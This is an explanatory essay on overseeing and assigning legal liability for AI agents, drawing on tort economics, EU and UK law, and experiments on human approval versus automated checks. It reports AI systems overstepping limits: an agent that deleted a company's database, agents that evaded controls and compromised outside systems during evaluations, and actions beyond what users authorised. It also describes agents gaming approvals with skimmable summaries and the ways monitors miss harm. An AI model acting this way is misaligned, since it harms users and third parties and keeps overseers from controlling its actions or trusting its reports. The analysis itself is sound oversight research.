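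Wu and colleagues tested the second model with and without the summary on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool would damage a file, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Without the summary, the second model blocked the command in 62% of the harmless tasks, and damage still occurred in 18% of the dangerous ones. With the summary, these figures fell to 1% and 8%. Auto mode allowed damage in 63% of the dangerous tasks, but the researchers ran it with another company's model as the checker, so this result doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

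Caper can restore only what is inside its workspace. A retailer could test a refund against a copy of its accounts, but if it sent $5,000 to a customer's bank, restoring a snapshot wouldn't reverse the payment.

### Actions that are hard to undo or hard to check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven features of a task that matter when someone delegates it. Two are especially useful for setting limits on a delegate's freedom. The first is reversibility, or how far one can undo the effects. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it isn't. The second is verifiability, or how easily one can check the result. Code with good tests is easy to verify, whereas open-ended research is not.

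Applied to a retailer, the two features suggest different controls:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Labelling a request "damaged item": let the agent act and correct errors automatically | Drafting a reply to an angry customer: let the agent write it, and read a sample |
| **Hard to undo** | Paying a refund that must match the order record: have software compare the two before payment | Reporting a customer to the police for fraud: have a person decide |

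Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get access only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. They would let the system automatically reassign a failed step to another delegate if the step is reversible, but a failure in a critical, irreversible step should stop the work or bring in a person.

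Supporters of this position also recommend dividing a task until each part is easy to verify. Software can't easily check whether a refund is fair, but it can much more easily check whether the warehouse received the item, whether the amount exceeds the price and whether the customer has already had a refund. The human reviewer can then concentrate on the judgements that remain, such as whether to make an exception for a loyal customer.

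The proposal is a framework, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much harm these rules would prevent. Whether an action can be reversed also depends partly on the system. On Railway, the same deletion came with a 48-hour undo period if a person made it by clicking a button, but with none if a program sent the command. A company that can't afford more approvers may therefore be able to make more of its actions reversible instead.

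### Cases that nobody foresaw

Critics object that no set of rules can cover every situation. A fraudster can stay below a refund cap, and the same cap can block legitimate refunds. For example, a flood at a warehouse may entitle 3,000 customers to refunds on a day when the cap allows only 1,000.

However, some limits work even if nobody predicts the cause of a problem. A limit on Knight's total position would have stopped the orders even if nobody at the firm had foreseen that a technician would miss a server and revive a function unused since 2003. The retailer's daily cap likewise applies whether the cause is fraud, a software fault or a badly written policy.

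Setting limits in advance doesn't work for harms that are difficult to measure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages email for the head of a research group. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but couldn't detect it from any single refusal.

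Supporters of this position reply to the objection about unforeseen cases that instructions must be explicit and open to revision but need not be complete. The person in charge should specify the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the values it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask. She then reviews what happened and revises the instructions. In this example, she could tell the agent to keep two hours a week for students and to ask her before declining a third student in a row. For the flooded warehouse, the retailer could have the agent call a manager when refunds reach the cap.

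Learning by revising limits after a mistake is reasonable when the first mistake is a few declined meetings, but much less reassuring when it could be a deleted database. People may also learn too little from a warning. In October 2011, Knight accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

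The values in such instructions are also harder to enforce than a spending cap. A payment system can refuse a $501 charge, but only a person or another AI model can judge whether an agent has given enough weight to students, and an AI model will make errors like auto mode's. Baum and colleagues accept that limits set in advance need other oversight too, and that instructions don't amount to control if no mechanism can make the agent follow them.

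They also argue that whoever sets the instructions is answerable for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. By this standard, PocketOS owed its customers an explanation for the missing bookings, even though only Railway could have delayed the deletion.

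## The position that whoever deploys the software should answer for the outcome

PocketOS couldn't add a delay to its data host's system, but it chose the host, the coding agent and the access it gave them. Supporters of deployer liability want the law to focus on the company that makes such choices. If that company pays for the harm its agent does to other people, it has a reason to find whichever control works best for its own business, and legislators don't need to decide where to place human control.

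Liability can also make a company care about losses it would otherwise ignore, such as those of customers whose refunds the agent wrongly declines. Suppose these refusals would cost customers $100,000 a year if the retailer did nothing, and the retailer has three ways to reduce them:

| Control | Yearly cost of the control | Remaining loss to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
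| Automated check of each refusal against the warehouse records | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| The same check, plus an overseer who samples refusals | $30,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Human approval of every refusal | $120,000 | $5,000 | $125,000 |

A retailer that never compensates anyone will do nothing to prevent losses. If it has to cover all its customers' losses, it will choose the check and the overseer, which together have the lowest total cost. A law requiring human approval of every refusal would raise that total by $80,000 a year. If a better check later becomes available for $15,000 and leaves only $12,000 in losses, the retailer will switch to it without waiting for the law to change.

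All this depends on customers recovering their losses. The automated check pays for itself only if they recover more than one sixth, and the overseer is worth adding only if they recover more than 80%. Few people will sue over $50, and a retailer that expects to pay a tenth of the losses will add neither, so small harms spread over many customers probably need a regulator or collective lawsuits as well.

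### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. In *Liability for Accidents*, an economics survey, Shavell (2005) notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

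In the basic model, a company spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimises

x + p(x)h

which is the "Total" column in the table. A strictly liable company pays both terms, so it minimises the same sum. Under negligence, the court sets the required care at the best level, and the company takes exactly that much. Any less would make it liable, and any more would gain it nothing. Both rules therefore lead the retailer to choose the check and the overseer. The remaining $15,000 falls on the retailer under strict liability and on the customers under negligence.

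The two rules have different effects on how much of an activity companies do, a distinction Shavell (1980) introduced in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose the retailer could extend the agent to a second line of products, saving $40,000 a year in wages, with the same control costs and remaining losses as the first. Under negligence, the retailer would spend $30,000 on control, keep $10,000 and go ahead, although its customers would lose $15,000. Under strict liability, it would lose $5,000, so it would leave the work to people. This matters a good deal for software because a company can give an agent ten times as much work without hiring anybody.

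Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they need to know only the harm. Under negligence, they must determine both the best level of care and the care the company took, and the required standard can't include care that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and the equivalent in an approval step is how carefully the approver reads. A retailer accused of negligence can point to a clerk who signed off every refusal. If the retailer is strictly liable, her signatures are no defense, and it has a reason to find out whether she reads the cases.

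The drawback is that victims who always receive full compensation have no reason to be careful themselves. Courts can deal with this by denying compensation to careless victims, but then they have to judge the victim's care instead.

### Agents that have no intentions

Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a language model invents a criminal record for a politician, asking what the program knew makes little sense, and perhaps nobody at the company that runs it saw the text.

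In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that rules that depend on intention could let the people behind AI programs escape liability. The law considers intention partly to protect human freedom, since people might stop speaking if an honest mistake could ruin them. AI programs have no such freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would presume that the programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and would hold the people and organisations that use them to objective standards of conduct.

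Ayres and Balkin argue that deployers shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with software. Under this principle, a company can't escape a contract on the grounds that it didn't know what its software agent was agreeing to. If an agent does the work of a financial adviser who must put clients first, the company owes clients the same high standard. Deployers aren't always strictly liable, since they are held to whatever standard applied to the human. The principle also allows claims against developers, whom Ayres and Balkin would treat much like the makers of a badly designed product.

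In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to describe software as acting intentionally. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They also propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They don't think this requires making the software a legal person, so the practical question is still which person or company answers for it.

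The law on human agents is not a fully reliable basis for holding deployers liable, because a principal's liability for a delegate often depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes a warning that applying this rule to AI would create a perverse incentive, since companies could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. For example, a retailer might improve its legal position by removing the person who oversees its software.

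Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The first question depends on who had the safety test results and who could change the agent's design or operation. Kolt also finds a useful model in the rule that a principal is liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising a delegate. That rule would cover a retailer that bought an unsuitable agent or never checked its work, even if nobody was at fault for any individual refund.

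A high standard can backfire, though. Agency law holds delegates with special skills to a higher standard, so a specialised medical agent might face a stricter one than a general agent. Kolt points out that large developers might therefore avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money and weaker safety work.

### When the company can't pay

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $50,000 a year is worth buying. But a company with $1 million in assets can't lose more than $1 million. Its expected loss is only $10,000 a year, so it skips the precaution.

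Economists call such a company "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that it will tend to take too little care and to engage in risky activities too often. In this example, a company would buy the precaution only if it had more than $5 million in assets. The $1 million company would also run the agent for a profit of only $30,000 a year, because it expects to lose only $10,000. Society would be better off without the service, since even the safe version costs $50,000 to provide.

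Negligence works slightly better if the precaution only reduces the risk, say from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, the precaution then saves a company 0.8% of its assets on average, so only a company with at least $6.25 million will spend the $50,000. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from all liability, which is worth 1% of its assets, so $5 million is enough. The company with $1 million won't take the precaution under either rule.

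Software probably makes this problem more common, because a few people with little money can now run agents that deal with millions of customers. A large company can also create the problem deliberately by putting its agent in a subsidiary with few assets.

The usual reply is that the company could insure itself fully. Victims would then get their $10 million, and the premium would reflect the danger. But a fair premium is $100,000 a year, nine-tenths of which covers losses the company would never have paid. Its owners have little reason to buy that insurance voluntarily, so the law would have to require it, as it does for drivers.

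Whether compulsory insurance also prevents harm depends on whether the insurer can verify the precaution. If it can, it can charge $100,000 without the precaution and almost nothing with it, and the company will spend the $50,000. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves its money. Some companies may even become less careful. One with $8 million in assets would have bought the precaution to avoid an expected loss of $80,000, but full insurance removes that reason. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds more generally that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't. The law could instead require companies to hold $10 million, but this would exclude small companies whose services are worth more than the risk.

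An insurer can fairly easily check whether a company has a payment cap or a separate backup, but not whether an overseer is paying attention. Insurance is therefore likely to push companies towards limits set in advance, even though liability was supposed to let them choose their own form of control.

Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly unrelated. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $100,000 a year to insure the agent described above. The premiums total $100 million, enough to pay the ten claims an insurer would expect. But if all the companies use the same underlying model, a single fault could produce 1,000 claims at once, worth $10 billion.

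### How courts and legislatures have responded

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows how easily ordinary negligence law can apply to a deployer. The passenger had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it had caused a loss. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website, but it couldn't explain why customers should have to check one page against another, and the tribunal found the airline careless.

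The airline also lost because it didn't submit enough evidence. It relied on a contract term but didn't submit that part of the contract. It also gave no figure for the bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted the passenger's estimate of $380 each way and assumed that better evidence would not have helped the airline. The tribunal awarded $812.02 in total, including $650.88 as compensation for the fares. The award came almost 15 months after the passenger first applied for a refund, which helps explain why few people pursue small claims.

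Under the State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no defendant who had won with this argument, and gave Air Canada as an example of one that had tried.

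The law may therefore have little practical effect. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that the draft might exclude evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was at fault. The final version expressly allows all three kinds of evidence, and claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

Developers could bring back much of the barred argument by appealing to foreseeability. A developer can't claim that its agent acted by itself, but it can claim that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recognised that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers don't foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a new or obscure chain of events should not excuse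 developers. This seems reasonable. Knight Capital may not have foreseen the missed server, but anyone could have predicted that faulty trading software might send many mistaken orders. Kolt is unsure whether a foreseeability requirement suits AI agents, given how unpredictable they are.

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some harms, but mainly for the companies that make the software. Its new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the directive covers AI systems and software that customers use online, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand is also liable. The injured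 person must show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive protects individuals against injury and damage to their property or private data, but not against purely financial losses. It would therefore help a family whose house burned down because an agent mismanaged the heating, but not the retailer that lost $5,000, the passenger who overpaid for a flight or PocketOS, whose data belonged to a business.

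A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National laws still govern these claims.

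The debate has since reopened. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links renewed calls for legislation to recent incidents involving AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about such legislation. One Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative.

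### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Most of these laws determine who pays after an accident. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more ambitious because it transfers accountability from a person to a company when the car takes control.

A company that wants the government to authorise a self-driving car must put itself forward as the "authorised self-driving entity". This company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, takes responsibility for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. It needs good financial standing, which partly addresses the problem of companies that can't pay. A car doesn't qualify if somebody has to watch it or the road in case they need to intervene immediately, so the company can't rely on an attentive passenger to make an unsafe system safe.

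The "user-in-charge" is a person in the car who could take control but isn't driving. While the self-driving feature is on, she is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, regulators can investigate or penalise the company, or suspend its authorisation. The user keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

The car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take over. Her immunity ends when she takes control or the period runs out. She may therefore read a book on the motorway, but not sleep through the demand. For cars with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator is responsible for oversight.

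The immunity concerns criminal offences. For injuries, the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to find the fault in the software before being compensated.

The 2024 Act became law in May of that year, but the authorisation scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Until the scheme starts, nobody can be a user-in-charge, and people who use driver-assistance features are still legally drivers.

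A similar law for refund agents would make the developer answer for decisions the agent makes alone, and a clerk only for cases she has had a fair chance to consider. It would be harder to write than the Act. Under the Act, the government can measure a car against a careful and competent human driver, and one company can take responsibility for the whole vehicle. A retailer keeps changing its agent's instructions, permissions and data after buying it, so a government test of the original product would soon be out of date.

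### Developer or deployer

Developers can argue that they don't control what happens after a sale, since only the deployer knows, for example, that it has connected the agent to its payroll system. Deployers can reply that they can't inspect or repair the model. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, find support for both sides in American law, because software resembles both a product and a service. If it is a product, an injured person can usually claim against any company in the supply chain, often without proving carelessness. If it is a service, the court asks whether the provider took reasonable care, and the deployer may be liable for choosing or supervising the agent badly. Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

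One approach puts liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a flaw in a model makes 1,000 retailers' agents misread bulk orders, and each retailer's customers lose $5,000 a year. The developer could repair the model for $100,000, while adding a $1,000 check at every retailer would cost $1 million in total, so the developer should fix the flaw. By the same test, the retailer should be the one to remove its agent's access to the payroll system.

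In theory, the law could make the deployers liable and let them arrange the repair by contract. Each retailer would pay the developer $100 for the repair and save $900. Gabison and Xian also see contracts as the way to divide the risk, once legislators and courts have clarified who is initially liable. But a retailer may not know about the flaw, and a small customer can rarely negotiate with a large supplier. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan, for example, leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. Such a contract also doesn't bind an injured person who never signed it.

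Ayres and Balkin would divide the duties by role. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third offer it to the public, and each would owe the care appropriate to its part. This seems fairer than making the deployer pay for everything, but the victim then has to work out which company was at fault. A simpler arrangement would let victims claim from the deployer and let the deployer recover from the developer, much as Britain's motor insurers can. This would work only if contracts couldn't remove all of the developer's liability. Rossini (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that legal gaps remain, especially for developers.

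Sometimes the developer is also the deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI systems had evaded technical controls during its cybersecurity evaluations and compromised outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) argues that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, but that loss of control raises harder questions. A rule aimed only at deployers would have to treat a developer as a deployer when it runs its own tests. California's wording already includes developers. The EU directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons.

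### Proving what caused the harm

Even when the law is clear about who should pay, the claimant has to prove what went wrong. The Air Canada tribunal applied the usual civil standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. That standard can defeat a good claim against a developer. Suppose an update raises an agent's error rate from 5% to 8% without preventing any of the old errors. The chance that the update caused any particular customer's error is then three in eight, or 37.5%, so a court that considers each claim separately on these figures would reject them all.

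Detailed logs can provide better evidence about the individual case. If the retailer has saved the order, the agent's instructions, the data it received and the version of the model, an expert can run the same case again. The expert needs to run it many times because the same request can produce different behaviour each time, one of the weaknesses that Gabison and Xian list. If the agent makes the mistake in 60 of 100 runs with the new version and 5 of 100 with the old one, the update accounts for about 92% of the risk in this case, and the customer should win. The test is possible only if the developer has kept the old version.

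Logs can separate the deployer's mistakes from the developer's in the same way. An expert could restore the retailer's original refund policy and leave the model unchanged, then do the reverse. If the error occurs only with both the unclear policy and the faulty model, the experiment will show that either company could have prevented it, and a court will still have to decide how much each should pay.

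A victim may not know whose agent did the damage. For example, an agent might make 500 false bookings at a restaurant and disappear. Kolt describes a proposal for logs, continuous monitoring, and identifiers that would show that an AI agent was involved in an activity. If a register linked each identifier to a deployer, the restaurant would know whom to sue. Criminals could leave the identifier off, so businesses would have to refuse or restrict agents that don't have one.

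Logs would often incriminate the company that keeps them, which gives it a reason to record very little. To counter this, a court can follow the Air Canada tribunal's approach and assume that any records the company should have kept but can't produce would have helped the other side.

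## Do people or automated checks catch more harmful actions?

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes needs to know whether people or automated checks stop more harm. Anthropic tested both on the same actions before making Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, the default.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands.

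The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, 943 (89.6%) would have been blocked, about half a percentage point more than the check blocked alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones a company would most need people to catch. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

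Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate didn't change. The decline looks like approval fatigue, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

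The setting may have made the testers look worse than real users. They worked in a test environment, had no code of their own to lose, and may have wanted to finish and collect their pay. In other ways the test was easier than real use, because every session contained a clearly dangerous command, whereas a developer might go for months without seeing one. The experiment also covers only one kind of decision, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing.

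A catch rate is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of harmful actions. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for the testers, so it isn't clear how much of their 13.6% came from recognizing harmful actions rather than from a general tendency to say no.

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users did have something to lose, which partly answers the objection about the test environment. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The safety systems may also flag harmless sessions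 more readily in auto mode, which would lower the share of harmful ones even if the automated check prevented nothing.

### What these rates would mean for refunds

The testers' catch rates are useful for a rough calculation about refund clerks, although the two jobs differ. Reviewing all 1,000 of the retailer's daily requests saves more money than it costs only if the catch rate is above about 34%. Reviewing just the 50 largest does so at any rate above 2%.

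| Catch rate | Daily gain from reviewing all 1,000 | Daily gain from reviewing the 50 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | –$1,703 | $150 |
| 13.6% (testers overall) | –$1,191 | $580 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | –$989 | $750 |

Selective review makes money at all three rates, while universal review loses it. So approval can be worth paying for even when reviewers are very inattentive, if they review the right actions.

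If the $5,000 error happens only one day in ten, the break-even rate for selective review rises to 20%, and a clerk who catches 13.6% loses the retailer $32 a day. The retailer would then need a clerk who reads more carefully than the testers did, or a cheaper way to check.

### Requests, code and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably for harmless actions, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It surveyed 203 developers about how often they approve various kinds of action without close review.

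Almost two thirds often did so for at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many people who carefully review an agent's code apparently don't take the same care over what the agent does while writing it.

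Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. Even so, they make it harder to dismiss Anthropic's result on the grounds that the testers didn't own the code.

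Users reject 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for single actions. They may judge plans better than single actions because misunderstandings are often visible in a plan, and the person who set the task knows best what she meant. In the survey, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

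A sensible plan can still lead to disaster. "Fix the mismatched credential" would have been a reasonable plan for the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but the danger came from an access token the agent found while working. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan therefore works as a control only if something else keeps the agent to it.

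To find out how many harmful plans get through, a researcher would have to hide a harmful step in some plans, as Anthropic did with single commands. I can only guess, but people probably catch more misunderstandings in plans and miss most technical dangers.

### Evidence from other decisions

People have overseen automated advice in courts, banks and hospitals for much longer than they have overseen coding agents. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws and official guidance. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some stress human discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that the great majority of the research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm.

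Part of the problem is automation bias, which can also lead people to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. It persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine's output. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

People also reject advice they should have accepted. American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An overseer who often overrides the software can therefore still make decisions worse. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors.

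An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found a similar problem among professionals. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well in an earlier task. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

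The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. But even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that policy should rely less on individual overseers and more on a system that corrects both human and AI biases.

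The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average hides a large difference, which two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate:

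| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be good at knowing when to trust the AI, while those who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it in the wrong cases.

This supports human approval where the approver knows something the software doesn't, such as what a customer said on the phone. It is evidence against asking people to second-guess software on tasks the software does better. But in over 95% of the systems in the analysis, the person made the final decision and could discard a correct answer. If an approver can refuse actions but can't release ones the automated check has blocked, she can't lower the catch rate. The drawbacks are then the time she spends and any harmless actions she refuses.

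Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents in *AutoAnalysis* to find and analyse studies of generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although dividing the work may not have been the cause.

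AI support has clearly helped in some areas of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and reduced the reading work by 44%. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, by contrast, doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

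### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that overseers can lose skill as machines take over their work. Operators of more reliable machines are therefore less prepared for a rare failure. Bainbridge also pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part.

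A refund clerk who used to decide 100 cases a day learned what an ordinary return looks like. If she now only approves what the agent proposes, she may remember this for a while, but a new colleague may never learn it.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations, but it wasn't a randomised trial. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

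A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

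The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall of about five percentage points among experienced doctors, close to the six points in the earlier study. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable worry, but nobody has shown how large or lasting it is, and colonoscopy studies are weak evidence of how fast a refund clerk's judgement would fade.

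### Whether better design would help

Mitchell and colleagues see results like the 13.6% as a reason to redesign oversight, not to abandon it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because developers build approval steps around the agent instead of the person. Few people would decide well when a coding agent interrupts their other work to get instant approval for a command whose context they may not have followed.

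The problem may also reinforce itself. If a developer uses approvals to train the next version of an agent, the agent can learn from hasty approvals to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which help it win approval without improving its work.

Besides the pauses, training and rotation they recommend, Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes that would suit a refund queue:

- The clerk reviews related actions as a batch, so that a changed address, a replacement and a refund to the same customer appear together.
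- For the riskiest payments, the screen asks what evidence would change her mind before she can approve.
- The clerk who approves refunds has no target for how many she closes, and doesn't benefit from their approval.
- The employer plants known errors, called canaries, to find out whether she catches them.

The canaries seem especially useful, because they measure the catch rate directly. (Anthropic's dangerous command was in effect a canary.) Suppose the retailer plants one false refund a day among the 50 largest, and sets the payment system to block it whatever the clerk decides. After 30 days, a clerk who has caught 4 is clearly doing worse than one who has caught 20. Canaries also give the clerk a reason to read, because she meets errors more often. If a real $5,000 error occurs one day in ten, adding a daily canary means she meets eleven times as many errors.

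But this is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a clerk may learn to recognise the planted cases without getting better at finding real ones. They combine remedies from earlier research with some new ones, but don't test whether the combination works for people who oversee agents.

Anthropic's figures suggest that reducing fatigue won't be enough. If breaks and rotation kept every tester as alert as at the start, the catch rate would be about 17%, half the rate the retailer needs to review every refund. Changing what approvers see may help more. In the developer survey, people who inspected diffs, which show what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny. Perhaps careful people are more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize sensitive actions, but a list of changes is also easier to check than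 a command whose effects one has to imagine.

### Where automated checks fail

The check's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. The same product has done worse on other tests:

| What the check had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 89% of 1,053 |
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user authorised (an earlier version) | 83% of 52 |
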